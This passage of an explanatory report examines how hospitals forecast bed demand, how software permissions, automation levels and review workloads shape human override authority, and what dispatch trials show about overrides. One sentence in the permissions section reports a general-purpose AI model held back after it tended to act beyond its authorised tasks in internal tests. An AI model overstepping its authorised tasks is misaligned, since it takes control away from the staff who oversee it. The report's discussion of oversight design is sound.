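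But the forecasts may have been biased. Operations with several procedures overran 75 per cent of the time, against about 60 per cent for single procedures, which suggests overconfidence about complex cases. Surgeons can also have reason to underestimate, since a shorter operation is easier to fit into the day. When Olivares and colleagues assumed, in line with earlier studies, that forecasts ran 20 per cent low, the implied cost of an idle hour dropped to about half that of an overrun hour. The bookings alone therefore can't show whether the hospital gave little weight to staff working late or gave it a lot of weight but relied on optimistic forecasts.

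If a hospital records the forecast and the ratio separately, it can more easily tell whether it ran short because it misjudged demand or because it had accepted the risk. Olivares and colleagues leave it to hospital administrators to judge whether the implied costs match the hospital's objectives. That seems right, but administrators need to see the ratio in a form they can judge. A ratio of nine to one means planning to run short one day in ten, and three to one means one day in four. A medical director might approve "shortage weight = 3" without much thought but object strongly to a plan to run short one day in four.

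### Supplies already in place

Moving supplies before an emergency can settle a decision that people think they have left open. Suppose the region in the winter surge keeps ten spare ventilators. On Monday a forecast shows the greatest need at Hospital B, and a lorry takes eight of the ventilators there. By Thursday the shortage is at Hospital A instead, and snow has closed the road from Hospital B. The coordinator still has full authority over the region's ventilators, but she can send Hospital A only the two left in the store. Sending the lorry on Monday was the allocation decision, though it may have looked like routine logistics.

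Hospitals make a similar commitment when they divide beds between wards and a common pool that a central team can assign. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) simulated this choice in *Designing Governance Boundaries for Hospital Bed Management*. In their model, every ward puts a share α of its beds in the pool and keeps the rest. The hospital sets α before it knows demand, which limits what the bed manager can do on the day.

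If staff can always use a pooled bed immediately and at no cost, full pooling is at least as good as any other arrangement, because any allocation that is possible with some beds reserved for wards is also possible with none reserved.

Pooled beds are harder to use in practice because someone must confirm that the receiving ward has the nurses and skills for the patient, approve the move and carry it out. These steps may take longer when several wards are short at the same time. Wang and colleagues simulated two 50-bed wards with average demand of about 48 and 46 beds. When they added a penalty for coordination, partial pooling (α below 1) performed best, but its gain over full pooling fell below the threshold they had set for a meaningful difference. Partial pooling was clearly better only when some pooled beds also became unusable in the busiest 15 per cent of cases. The same pattern appeared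 with five and ten wards.

A small loss of usable beds was enough to change the result. Under the model's formula, a hospital that pools all 100 beds loses the use of 2.8 of them at busy times. The loss grows with the square of the share pooled, so a hospital that pools half its beds loses only 0.7. Some of the advantage of partial pooling therefore comes from this assumption, which has yet to be checked against real transfers. The model also weights each patient without a bed at 10 or 12 and each idle bed at 1, so its result depends on the same kind of ratio as the stocking rule. Wang and colleagues did not fit the model to any hospital and do not offer it as a guide to the right α.

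The simulation is still a useful warning that staff in a command centre can see every empty bed but be able to fill fewer of them than they think. Wang and colleagues want hospitals to decide in advance who has the authority to override a ward's claim to its own beds, and under what conditions.

### Thresholds and defaults

A threshold attached to a forecast can start action without anyone deciding again, as in the medical director's October plan or the pre-agreed triggers that disaster agencies use.

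*Managing admission and discharge processes in intensive care units* develops policies for units that are short of capacity, including keeping a certain number of beds free for emergencies inside the hospital and diverting ambulances once the number of critical patients reaches a threshold. The paper also maps the trade-off between medical and monetary goals, so a hospital that adopts one of these thresholds is choosing how to balance the two, probably without the knowledge of the patients whose ambulances are diverted.

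Even a threshold based on evidence leaves room for choice. According to *Prospective comparison of econometric, machine learning, and foundation models*, the harm from keeping admitted patients waiting in the emergency department is especially pronounced when hospital occupancy exceeds 85 to 90 per cent. In a 505-bed hospital, that range spans about 25 patients. Managers who act at 85 per cent instead of 90 will cancel more operations that could have gone ahead but leave fewer people in corridors.

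A threshold also makes forecast errors more serious. Suppose the London hospitals had agreed to open a surge ward whenever the forecast passed a fixed number of beds. In the autumn that rule might have worked reasonably well. Under Omicron, the hospitals could have followed it and opened wards for patients who never came, and surge capacity is costly and takes time to open. The fault would lie in leaving the rule attached to a forecast that had stopped working, not in any decision made that week. Whoever approves a threshold should therefore also specify how large the forecast error can get before the threshold no longer applies.

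Defaults are less visible because they determine what happens when nobody acts. Acosta-Perez and colleagues describe a common default in which clinicians who place patients often keep general beds empty for people coming out of surgery or intensive care, because they fear having none later. Both groups have a good claim, since surgical patients need a bed after their procedure and a patient who is ready to leave intensive care is taking up a bed there. But people in the emergency department wait longer as a result. A reliable discharge forecast at noon could let staff release some of the held beds, although the study did not test whether they would.

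Staff can also allocate a bed by default when they reserve it for a patient who is forecast to be ready to move. If that patient is delayed, the bed stays empty while other patients who are ready wait. Wang and colleagues cite research on this problem with early assignment. A simple remedy is to let the booking expire after an hour or two unless someone renews it.

### Shortages that leave no record

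Forecasters usually estimate demand from past use. But a hospital with 44 beds never records more than 44 patients in bed at once, however many people need one. In Wang and colleagues' model, admissions equal demand or capacity, whichever is smaller, so admission figures alone don't show unmet demand. *Optimization-driven framework to understand health care network costs and resource allocation* uses the term "leaked demand" for patients who are turned away because resources are scarce and who seek care elsewhere.

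The stocking example shows how the error grows with each round of forecasting. The hospital with the three-to-one ratio staffs 44 beds. True demand stays at a mean of 40 with a standard deviation of 6, but the hospital does not record patients who find no bed. Its occupancy records therefore have a mean of 39.1 and a standard deviation of 4.7. An analyst who fits the next forecast to those records and applies the same ratio will recommend 42 beds. With 42 beds, recorded occupancy falls further, so the following round gives 41, as do all later rounds. With 41 beds, the hospital runs short on 43 per cent of days instead of the one day in four it intended.

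Checking the forecasts would not expose this, because the analyst would be comparing them with the same records. The effect is smaller at a hospital with more beds to begin with. One that starts at 48 beds, with the nine-to-one ratio, drops only to 47, because it seldom fills up and its records miss little need. Across a region, the records would therefore understate need most at the hospitals that run out of beds most often. The arithmetic shows that this loop can happen but not how large its effect usually is, and published measurements from real hospitals are hard to find.

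In Palmer and colleagues' data, the Scottish unit's count of available beds could fall below zero when it opened beds it had no funding for. The researchers treated those days as having no beds available, which is reasonable if the question is whether a bed is free. But the forecast then cannot show whether the unit is full or three patients over its funded capacity.

Hospitals can break the loop by recording requests as well as admissions, including refused transfers, diverted ambulances, cancelled operations and hours spent waiting. Analysts can also use standard statistical methods to treat a full day as evidence that demand was *at least* 44. However, a hospital may prefer not to keep a record of the people it turned away.

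### Effects on patients

Most of the research measures only how accurate the forecasts are. *Optimizing Emergency Response in Hospitals* (Petanidis, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 142 articles on surge planning and found that forecasting was advancing, but that measures of hospitals' readiness lacked a common standard and ethical considerations remained a gap. *Artificial Intelligence for Predicting Length of Stay for General Surgery Patients* (Blum, Glynatsis and colleagues, 2026) screened 4,115 records, found nine studies that qualified, and described the clinical usefulness of such models as unclear. The London team reports that senior leaders used its forecasts in planning, but it evaluated the forecasts' errors, not what the leaders did differently because of them. Studies from 2026 that measure a forecasting tool's effect on decisions or patients are hard to find.

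Some developers are bringing forecasts closer to individual patients. In the Brazilian state of Rio Grande do Norte, doctors known as regulators assign beds in public hospitals through a shared platform. In *Artificial intelligence applied to bed regulation in Rio Grande do Norte*, Barreto, Farias and colleagues (2024) trained models on the platform's records to predict whether a patient would be discharged or die, and proposed them as an aid to the regulators. The most accurate model was right 87.77 per cent of the time. But the inputs included the patient's length of stay and final bed type, which regulators do not know when they assign a bed. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how well the model would perform at that point.

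Even with a perfect prediction, the regulator would still have to decide who gets the next bed. A high risk of death could be a reason to give a patient the bed, or to give it to someone more likely to benefit. If the software sorts patients by predicted risk, whoever chose whether the highest or lowest risk comes first has set an allocation rule.

The clearest measured effect on patients comes from a project that used no machine learning. *Planning for predictable emergency admissions to improve patient access and flow* describes a trauma and neurosurgery ward that planned to keep two beds free for emergency patients it could expect. Before the change, in 2012, staff moved an average of 0.35 patients a night out of the ward between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. to make room. Afterwards, they moved 0.18. The first period ran from April to November and the second from November to May, so the seasons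 differ, and before-and-after figures can easily mislead, as Bradford's falling death rate shows. But waking fewer injured patients to move them at night is a benefit in itself, and it came from an execution decision to leave beds empty. The ward kept the beds free more than 85 per cent of the time. The rest of the time, the hospital was at or above full occupancy and had none to keep free.

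## How is override authority built into a system?

The nurses on the trauma ward could keep two beds empty because no software was filling them. Once a system proposes who gets the next bed, the power to refuse depends on earlier choices by its designers and the hospital: which other systems the software can change, what happens when nobody answers, and how many proposals one person has to read in an hour. A hospital can get any of these wrong even if its policy leaves the decision to a human.

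### Permissions

Every program that connects to a hospital's systems uses an account whose permissions determine whether it can read data, change them, or both. A planning tool needs only read permission. It can read the bed board, the staff roster and the stock list, but it cannot change anything in the dispatch or ordering system. It puts its recommendations in a separate list, and when the bed manager agrees with one, she makes the change under her own login. If the tool fails, it can do no more by itself than add a bad entry to that list.

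Telling software to stay within its limits is a weaker safeguard than making it unable to exceed them. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI held back a general-purpose model after it tended to act beyond its authorised tasks in internal tests. The dispatch system should therefore refuse any command from the tool's account. Staff can check this before launch by sending a command from that account and seeing whether it fails.

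A tool without write permission can still commit resources through another system. Suppose the supplies department sets its ordering software to import the tool's forecast every night and order whatever looks short. The tool writes only to its own file, but its forecast still triggers orders. Anyone who reviews the tool's permissions therefore has to check what every system that reads the forecast does with it.

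A hospital that does want some automatic action can grant the tool a narrow write permission. The tool might be allowed to reserve a general-ward bed for up to 30 minutes and hold up to four beds at once, but not to cancel a booking that a person made. The hospital can also stop the tool simply by withdrawing that permission.

Staff also need the right permissions. A bed manager who may reassign beds but not postpone operations can override only the bed assignments in a plan that does both. If only one login has override rights and its owner goes home at five, no one can override the system until that person returns.

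### What happens when nobody answers

*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. In the winter surge, software could collect the three hospitals' bed counts and forecast the shortage on its own, then propose a transfer that a person must accept, and leave a dispatcher to send the ambulance. For the choice of action, the paper uses a ten-level scale, which also shows whether the system acts or waits when a person doesn't respond.

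| Level | What the software does | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; people do the whole task | Nothing happens |
| 2 to 4 | Lists the options, narrows them to a few, or suggests one | Nothing happens |
| 5 (approval mode) | Carries out its suggestion once a person approves | Nothing happens |
| 6 (veto mode) | Waits a set time for an objection, then acts | The allocation takes effect |
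| 7 to 9 | Acts, then informs people always, on request, or when it selects a case to report | The allocation has already taken effect |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to people | The allocation has already taken effect |

Waiting for approval can be unsafe, because a patient whose transfer is pending stays in a full unit. Approval mode therefore needs a rule for when no one responds. For example, the system could send the recommendation to a named deputy after ten minutes.

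In veto mode, a coordinator who doesn't respond may have read the proposal and agreed, or may have been on the telephone. The software needs a way to distinguish the two. One way is to run the countdown only while she has recently confirmed that she is at her desk, and otherwise to wait for her approval. She then has to click every 15 minutes, which she will probably find irritating. The length of the countdown matters more for a transfer, where the patient may be on the road soon after it ends, than for a reserved bed, which staff can release later.

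In a third arrangement, the software acts automatically (level 7 or above) within set limits and drops to level 5 outside them. Kandikatla and Radeljić give an example from clinical trials, in which software processes reports of non-serious side effects by itself and passes those with coding discrepancies or unclear seriousness to a person. This works only if the software detects the cases it can't handle. A limit based on a fact the hospital can check, such as the number of beds left, doesn't depend on that.

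The limit can also depend on measured uncertainty. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called conformal prediction, in which the software produces a set of answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. The software goes ahead if the set has only one answer, and a person chooses if there are several. For certain tasks, people who choose from such a set do better than people who choose freely. The guarantee holds only while new cases resemble the old ones, and the London bed forecasts show how quickly that can change. The method also assumes that a right answer exists, which may be true when predicting whether a patient will need intensive care tomorrow but not when deciding which of two patients should get the last bed.

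The ten-level scale is useful for specifying what the software may do, but it does not show how a bed manager will use it. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation, agree with another researcher's criticism that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. Automatic bed counts can also save a bed manager an hour of telephone calls and leave her more time to think, although the scale implies that each step towards automation takes something away from people.

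### Can the bed manager use her authority?

Sterz and colleagues, who work in law, psychology, philosophy and computer science, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. On their definition, a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she meets four conditions:

- *causal power*: she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects;
- *epistemic access*: she knows enough about the situation and her options;
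- *self-control*: she can choose any of those options and carry it out;
- *fitting intentions*: she wants to do the job properly.

The first three together make someone morally responsible for the result, so a hospital that wants to hold its bed manager responsible for allocations has to make sure she has all three.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, build on these conditions and also consider the organisation around the person. Their framework came out of a 2025 research seminar, and they applied it on paper to four fields, including medical diagnostics and automated insulin delivery. Neither work tests whether hospitals that meet the conditions allocate beds better, so the conditions are more useful for identifying how oversight could fail than for showing how to make it succeed.

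An overseer has no real power to intervene if her choices are what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", which only seem to make a difference. Suppose a bed manager moves a patient from ward 4 to ward 6, and the system recalculates five minutes later and puts him back. To prevent this, her decision has to stand until a person lifts it or until an expiry time that she can see. Her override also fails if porters work from the system's list and never look at hers. Such arrangements may affect how people see their own part in events. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of human oversight, participants who had no meaningful choice before a drone crash felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash.

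Gaube and colleagues add that an intervention has to be feasible. If only one bed is free, a bed manager can use an override button to reject it, but the patient then has to stay in the emergency department.

A partial understanding is enough. The bed manager needs to know that the bed counts are 40 minutes old, that the tool has no data on nurses, and that accepting this proposal uses up the last isolation room, but she doesn't need to know the forecasting model's coefficients. Gaube and colleagues distinguish whether information is available, whether people notice it, and whether they interpret it correctly. If two nurses call in sick and only the roster system records it, the information isn't available to the bed manager. If it appears in grey type at the bottom of a crowded screen, she may miss it. If it appears as "−2", she may think it refers to beds rather than nurses.

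Sterz and colleagues use "self-control" to mean attention. Their example is someone who monitors a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. Severe lack of sleep has a similar effect. A bed manager who has accepted 50 good proposals in a row at four in the morning faces both problems. The better the tool, the more reasonable it is for her to turn her attention elsewhere, and after enough quiet nights this can become a habit that researchers call "learned carelessness". Telling her to concentrate won't help much, but shorter periods at the screen or doing some of the allocation herself might.

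People with override authority can have a motive not to use it, even without any bad intent. If a hospital judges its bed manager on how quickly patients leave the emergency department, and also asks her to stop unsafe moves to understaffed wards, every objection she makes counts against her. Sterz and colleagues describe the same role conflict in hiring, where a manager who must invite the best candidates is also supposed to correct unfair rankings. The hospital could give the safety check to someone who isn't judged on speed, or exclude overridden cases when it measures the bed manager's speed.

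Making people explain themselves has mixed effects too. It can encourage care, but overseers who have to file a report after each override may let a bad output through because they doubt they can justify changing it. Modi (2026), in *When AI Becomes Extra Work*, an essay on tools that advise clinicians, reports that in some organisations clinicians feel they must explain more when they ignore the software than when they follow it. Following it may then be the safer choice for the clinician, whatever she thinks of the advice. If accepting a bed takes one click and refusing it takes a form, the form works as a tax on refusing. A short list of reasons would ease this, and the hospital could ask for reasons on a random sample of acceptances as well. (What a record must contain is a matter of accountability.)

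The bed manager also needs organisational backing. Gaube and colleagues want hospitals to assign oversight explicitly, train people for it and give them time to do it. They warn about productivity targets that reward people for quickly accepting the AI's recommendations. When they tried the framework on a hiring system, they found a risk that two official overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other.

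They also separate oversight into layers. A real-time overseer handles individual outputs, a systemic overseer looks for patterns over days or weeks and can have the system changed, and a compliance overseer enforces rules and contracts. If the tool keeps proposing shared bays for patients with infections, the bed manager can correct each proposal, but she'll be correcting the same fault every night unless she can reach someone who can fix the tool. Modi similarly calls on hospital leaders to state when the software only advises, who has the final say, and how the hospital will judge overrides.

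### The screen and the job

People given a list of outputs to oversee tend to redo the work themselves. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran four workshops with 12 computer scientists and psychologists who had marked student work before. Each participant had 20 minutes to check 82 answers that a language model had marked, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Most began by marking every answer themselves and comparing their mark with the model's. They couldn't finish that way and later called the approach inefficient, and some felt frustrated or useless.

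When the groups designed their own screens on paper, all four added ways to sort or group the answers so that a person could review a subset. Participants wanted to see borderline fails, unusual answers and those the model was least certain about. Two groups dropped the accept-or-reject choice for each answer and kept a single button to finish the task, because deciding on every item had drawn them back into marking. One group separated finding errors from correcting them.

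In approval mode, an allocation takes effect only when the bed manager presses the accept button. If the hospital removes that button, every allocation the bed manager leaves alone goes through, and the hospital has moved from approval to spot checks. That may be sensible for a general-ward bed that staff can reassign later in the day, but it would be a poor way to send patients to another town.

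Sorting by the software's confidence can also hide mistakes. A tool with no data on nurses will give just as high a confidence score to a bed on a ward with no nurses to spare. The list should therefore mix some randomly chosen cases in with the uncertain ones, or nobody will check the confident mistakes at the bottom.

Participants also cared about the purpose of the work. One felt bad about taking marks away, while another, who tried to keep students from failing because of a model error, had a better experience. A bed manager might similarly want to see the next day whether the patient she redirected got a bed and whether the unit overflowed. Some participants wanted to discuss cases with the AI as they would with a colleague, and one group gave it a human-like name. Faas and colleagues warn that this could bias people towards accepting the AI's output.

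The workshops provide ideas more than proof. The participants were aged 20 to 32, nobody tested whether the paper designs helped people catch more errors, and marking exams does not require anyone to intervene within minutes.

People who see the system's score before forming their own view anchor on it, noticing the facts that agree with it and giving less weight to the rest. Sterz and colleagues describe two remedies. The software can make people think about a case for a while before they decide, which seems to reduce anchoring but makes them like the system less, or it can withhold its proposal until they have reached their own view. Staff in a busy control room could not reach their own view first for every bed, but a bed manager could choose a destination for each transfer between hospitals before seeing the tool's choice.

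This would also make a low override rate easier to interpret. If she independently picks the same bed as the tool in 19 blind cases out of 20, she is plainly still thinking, and she and the tool mostly agree. (Whether her choices are better is a question for evidence on human accuracy.)

All of this checking adds to clinicians' work. Modi writes that clinicians in hospital wards and intensive care can face dozens of alerts in a shift and must document many of them, whether or not they matter. She adds that tools from different vendors produce overlapping alerts and conflicting advice. She cites a study in which clinicians who received more alerts reported a higher workload and more emotional exhaustion, even though the alerts had become more accurate.

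### How much can one person review?

Suppose the bed manager's tool issues 40 recommendations an hour and she needs one minute for each. That leaves her 20 minutes for phone calls. At 100 recommendations an hour, she could not get through them all.

Delays build up even before the rate reaches 60 recommendations an hour. If recommendations arrive at random and ρ is the share of the hour that checking takes, the average wait before she starts on one is ρ / (2 × (1 − ρ)) minutes, a standard result for a queue with a fixed checking time. At 40 an hour, ρ is 2/3 and the wait is one minute. At 55 an hour, the wait is five and a half minutes, because she has almost no spare time to catch up when several arrive close together. The waits are longer if she doesn't drop everything else whenever a recommendation appears.

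If 100 recommendations arrive each hour and the reviewer clears 60, approval mode leaves her 40 further behind every hour. After three hours, 120 recommendations are waiting, and a new one will wait two hours. In veto mode with a ten-minute window, the list never gets that long, because about 40 allocations an hour take effect before she reaches them. She could also keep up by spending 36 seconds on each recommendation instead of a minute, and the dashboard would still show them all as reviewed.

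Adding a second reviewer makes the workload manageable again, with 100 minutes of work for every 120 minutes of reviewer time. If each reviewer covers half the wards, the average wait is two and a half minutes. If they share one list, the wait drops to just over one minute, but each may leave the awkward cases to the other. Staffing one more position around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or between four and five full-time staff before allowing for holidays and sickness. They would probably be experienced nurses whom the wards also need.

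The hospital could instead have the tool make fewer recommendations. A system that recalculates every few minutes may repeat itself, and some proposals would hardly change the chance of a shortage. If 30 of the 100 proposals are repeats and another 20 are trivial, dropping them leaves 50 minutes of work. Sterz and colleagues also suggest letting the overseer slow the system's output, which would help during a busy hour. Dropping repeats loses almost nothing, but dropping trivial proposals means setting a threshold below which the existing allocation stands without anyone considering a change.

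Or the bed manager could review only decisions that are irreversible or high-stakes. Suppose ten of the original 100 involve a transfer to another hospital or a cancelled operation. She can spend four minutes on each of these and let the other 90 take effect automatically. If she also checks nine of the 90, chosen at random, for a minute each, she spends 49 minutes in total.

| Response to 100 recommendations an hour | Review work per hour | What the hospital accepts |
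|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, no other change | 100 minutes | 40 an hour join a growing queue or take effect unread |
| Two reviewers | 100 minutes between them | Four to five more full-time staff |
| Drop repeats and trivial proposals | 50 minutes | Nobody considers the 20 trivial proposals |
| Review ten high-stakes cases and nine others | 49 minutes | 81 allocations an hour take effect unread |

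Only the last of these allows more than a minute for a hard decision, which is a strong argument for it. But the random checks won't catch most mistakes. If 2 per cent of the 90 automatic allocations an hour are wrong, that is 1.8 errors an hour, and a one-in-ten sample would find one about every five and a half hours, even if she recognised every error she saw. The sample can reveal a recurring fault in the tool, but it can't protect most of the patients affected by individual errors, so the hospital has to be confident that staff can easily undo the automatic allocations.

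How easily a decision can be reversed also changes during the day. Assigning a general-ward bed is easy to undo at ten in the morning with 15 others free, but at six in the evening, assigning the last one determines who spends the night on a trolley. A sensible limit would therefore require a person to review any recommendation that uses the last bed of its kind, however routine it looks.

### Manual fallback

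Every arrangement described so far depends on the software running. Gaube and colleagues treat handover, in which people take over when a system fails or reaches the limits of its competence, as the least demanding form of oversight. Keeping people ready to take over is still hard because automation changes how many are on duty and what they remember how to do, as ambulance services have learned when dispatch systems failed.

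In the hospital that reviews only high-stakes cases, the bed manager personally decides ten allocations an hour. If the tool stops, she must also decide the other 90, and each decision might take three minutes without the tool's calculations. All 100 would take 300 minutes of work an hour, enough to occupy five people. Skipping the 30 repeats and the 20 trivial changes would cut this to 150 minutes, which three people could handle. A fallback plan should therefore state which decisions staff will stop making and name the two colleagues the bed manager can call in.

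Skills are harder to replace at short notice. Gaube and colleagues warn that relying on AI can erode the expertise people need to oversee it, since they practise less and get less feedback. They cite a 2025 multicentre observational study that points to this risk among doctors who used AI during colonoscopies. They recommend investing in training and in maintaining skills. A bed manager, for example, could allocate beds by hand for one shift a month while the tool runs hidden from her. The hospital would learn whether she can still do it and could compare her decisions with the tool's.

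She also needs to know where patients are. A copy of the bed board, saved every half hour to a computer that doesn't depend on the main network, would show where they were shortly before the failure. A printed list of ward telephone numbers would let her find out what has changed since. She should be able to switch to manual working on her own authority. If she has to find an executive at two in the morning first, she may wait too long in the hope that the system recovers.

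Proposals that were pending when the system stopped should expire, so that it doesn't carry out outdated transfers when it restarts. Staff also have to record any patient moves made during the shutdown before the tool reads the bed board again, or its first recommendations will assign patients to occupied beds.

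## Do people's overrides make decisions better?

A bed manager who has the authority, time and information to override a recommendation can still make the allocation worse by overriding it. Her hospital can't tell whether her overrides help just by counting them.

### Measuring overrides

Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations in a month and 50 of them are wrong. Staff override 80 recommendations, correcting 30 of the errors but also replacing 50 good recommendations with worse ones. The override rate is 8 per cent, but it is more useful to know that staff caught 30 of the tool's 50 errors (60 per cent) and that 30 of their 80 overrides were right (37.5 per cent).

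Staff missed 20 of the tool's 50 errors and introduced 50 of their own, so the total rose from 50 to 70. But the tool's errors may do more harm. Perhaps it tends to send patients to wards that have no nurse for them, while a mistaken override usually puts a patient in the second-best bed. If an uncorrected tool error does five times as much harm as a mistaken override, total harm falls from 50 × 5 = 250 to 20 × 5 + 50 = 150.

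A less perceptive team could also override 80 recommendations and be right about only five.

| | No overrides | 80 overrides, 30 right | 80 overrides, 5 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| System errors left standing | 50 | 20 | 45 |
| Good recommendations spoiled | 0 | 50 | 75 |
| Total errors | 50 | 70 | 120 |
| Total harm (system error = 5, mistaken override = 1) | 250 | 150 | 300 |

Both teams have an override rate of 8 per cent, yet one reduces harm by two-fifths and the other increases it by a fifth. The override rate alone therefore cannot be used to judge whether overrides make decisions better.

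Whether overrides help depends on how often they are right and how much harm each kind of error does. If an uncorrected system error does w times as much harm as a mistaken override, each correct override prevents w units of harm and each mistaken one adds 1 unit. Overrides therefore reduce total harm as long as the share that are right is above 1 / (1 + w). That is more than one in six if w = 5, and more than half if the two kinds of error are equally harmful. Like the ratio in the stocking rule for beds, w is a value choice, and someone should approve it openly.

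Overrides can also go from helping to harming because the tool improves, even if staff judgement stays the same. Suppose the vendor updates the tool so that only 10 recommendations in 1,000 are wrong. Staff still catch 60 per cent of the errors and overrule about 5 per cent of the good recommendations, so they correct 6 errors and spoil 52 good recommendations. Total harm is now 72 with their overrides and 50 without them. A hospital that had measured its overrides only in the tool's first year would still think they helped.

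Automation bias lowers the share of errors caught, and algorithm aversion lowers the share of overrides that are right, so a hospital can have both problems at once. Neither measure identifies the cause, though. Staff may miss errors because they trust the tool too much, have only 15 seconds for each decision, or fear a complaint.

The hospital has to check a sample of the recommendations that staff accepted to calculate the share of errors caught, because the override log doesn't record errors nobody noticed. It also needs the log, because people's own accounts can be very inaccurate. Ellensen, Hunskaar and colleagues (2014), in *Variations in contact patterns and dispatch guideline adherence*, surveyed 272 operators at Norway's 19 emergency medical call centres about the national dispatch guideline, a rules-based set of symptom cards. The operators' average answer corresponded to using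 it in more than 75 per cent of emergency calls. But the paper also cites an earlier Norwegian study of drug-related emergencies, in which adherence was 99 per cent according to a questionnaire and 64 per cent according to the logs.

Judging whether an override was right is even harder, because nobody sees how the patient would have fared in the bed the manager rejected. Ambulance dispatch is easier to study because the crew soon finds out how ill the patient is.

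### Cardiac-arrest alerts in Copenhagen

Much of the evidence behind Green's doubts about human oversight comes from courts and laboratories, but researchers have also tested machine-learning models with dispatchers taking real calls. A dispatcher can tell a caller how to give chest compressions only after recognising that someone's heart has stopped. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) describes a randomised trial in Copenhagen that tested whether a model could help dispatchers recognise more arrests, or recognise them sooner.

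The model analyzed emergency calls and recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second. When the probability passed a set threshold, the software randomly assigned the call to one of two groups. In one group, the dispatcher saw a conspicuous alert on the screen, while in the other, the software only recorded the time of the alert. Dispatchers could ignore an alert, but if they accepted it, they had to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor immediately.

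The trial ran from September 2018 to December 2019. The main comparison covered only arrests that a national registry later confirmed. Dispatchers recognised 296 of the 318 arrests with a visible alert (93.1 per cent) and 304 of the 336 without one (90.5 per cent), taking about 1.7 minutes in both groups. They started instructions for chest compressions in 64.8 per cent of calls with a visible alert and 61.9 per cent of the others. Neither difference in rates was statistically significant.

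Across the 169,049 calls it processed, the model detected 85.0 per cent of cardiac arrests, while dispatchers recognised 77.5 per cent. In the group with visible alerts, the model was also about 20 seconds faster. If dispatchers in both groups had seen and accepted every alert, they would have recognised 54 arrests that they missed.

False alarms are one likely reason the dispatchers didn't improve. Only 17.8 per cent of the alerts were correct, whereas dispatchers were right 55.8 per cent of the time when they identified an arrest themselves. The model was better than the dispatchers at finding arrests but worse at ruling them out, so their reaction doesn't clearly amount to algorithm aversion.

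Accepting every alert might still have been the better policy. Dispatchers had already sent a full emergency response to about two-thirds of the false alarms. Doing the same for the rest would have added 1,519 urgent ambulance dispatches, an increase of 2.7 per cent, or about 28 for each additional arrest recognised. The extra dispatches would be worthwhile if missing an arrest does more than 28 times as much harm as an unnecessary urgent response. Many people would say it does, at least when there are spare ambulances.

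The timing suggests that the alerts hardly changed how dispatchers worked. On average, they recognised the cardiac arrest 20 seconds after seeing an alert, compared with 22 seconds after the alert would have appeared when it was hidden. They seem to have kept asking their own questions until they were satisfied.

Alerts also had little room to improve recognition. The trial counted only arrests that the model had detected, and dispatchers without a visible alert already recognised 90.5 per cent of those. Alerts could therefore have added at most 9.5 percentage points, but Blomberg and colleagues had planned the size of the trial around a difference of 10. A rough calculation from their figures gives a 95 per cent range for the effect of alerts from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 7. A modest benefit is quite possible, but the trial was too small to confirm it or rule it out.

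Blomberg and colleagues conclude that dispatchers did not comply with the alerts and that it is unclear whether more training would change this. They describe how dispatchers responded but report no interviews about why.

### Two patients and one ambulance

A more recent trial is closer to allocation. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) studied moments in two Swedish regions when an ambulance became free and at least two low-priority patients were waiting. A machine learning model scored each patient's risk from the answers and notes that nurses had recorded during the call. In a random half of these situations, the dispatcher's screen showed which patient had the highest score. Either way, the dispatcher then consulted the nurses and decided where to send the ambulance.

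The researchers judged each choice by comparing how ill the patients turned out to be. Ambulance crews measured vital signs such as pulse and temperature, which the researchers combined into a standard early warning score. They counted a choice as correct if the ambulance went first to the patient with the highest score, or if the scores were tied. The trial largely avoids the problem of the rejected bed because crews eventually saw most of the patients who had to wait.

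Dispatchers chose correctly in 62.5 per cent of 585 situations without the tool's advice and in 68.3 per cent of 660 situations with it. Choosing at random would have been correct 55.7 per cent of the time, so the tool nearly doubled their advantage over chance.

Dispatchers followed the tool's advice in 80.9 per cent of cases, so they overrode it about 126 times. Spangler and colleagues estimate that 72.2 per cent of the choices would have been correct if dispatchers had always followed the advice. On these figures, overrides changed a correct choice to a wrong one about 26 more times than they changed a wrong choice to a correct one. Dispatchers with the tool still did better than dispatchers without it.

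However, the trial left out many of the cases in which an override is most likely to help. Dispatchers did not ask for a comparison when something else mattered more than medical risk, such as where the patients were or whether one was outdoors and in danger of hypothermia. They had therefore already used much of their private knowledge, and the remaining overrides were probably mostly disagreements about which patient was sicker.

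The screen also showed whether the model's confidence was high or low. Its choice would have been correct 78.5 per cent of the time when confidence was high and 67.4 per cent when it was low. But dispatchers overrode it only slightly more often when confidence was low, following it 80.3 per cent of the time compared with 81.7 per cent when confidence was high. Spangler and colleagues estimate that following the model when its confidence was high and leaving the other cases to the dispatchers would have given 71.8 per cent correct choices, almost as many as following it every time. A service could therefore leave people a large share of the decisions with very little loss of accuracy.

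The result is fragile. The improvement from 62.5 to 68.3 per cent was barely statistically significant, and Spangler and colleagues say that repeating their random procedure for filling in missing data can change whether it is significant. They stopped before reaching the planned 1,500 situations because one of them needed the study for a doctoral thesis. They added the estimate for full compliance after planning the trial, and the trial covered only low-priority patients. Dispatchers also knew which group they were in, and some may have repeated a comparison when the software withheld its advice. If so, they wanted to see the tool's choice even though they sometimes rejected it, so they were probably not averse to it.

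### How little has been tested

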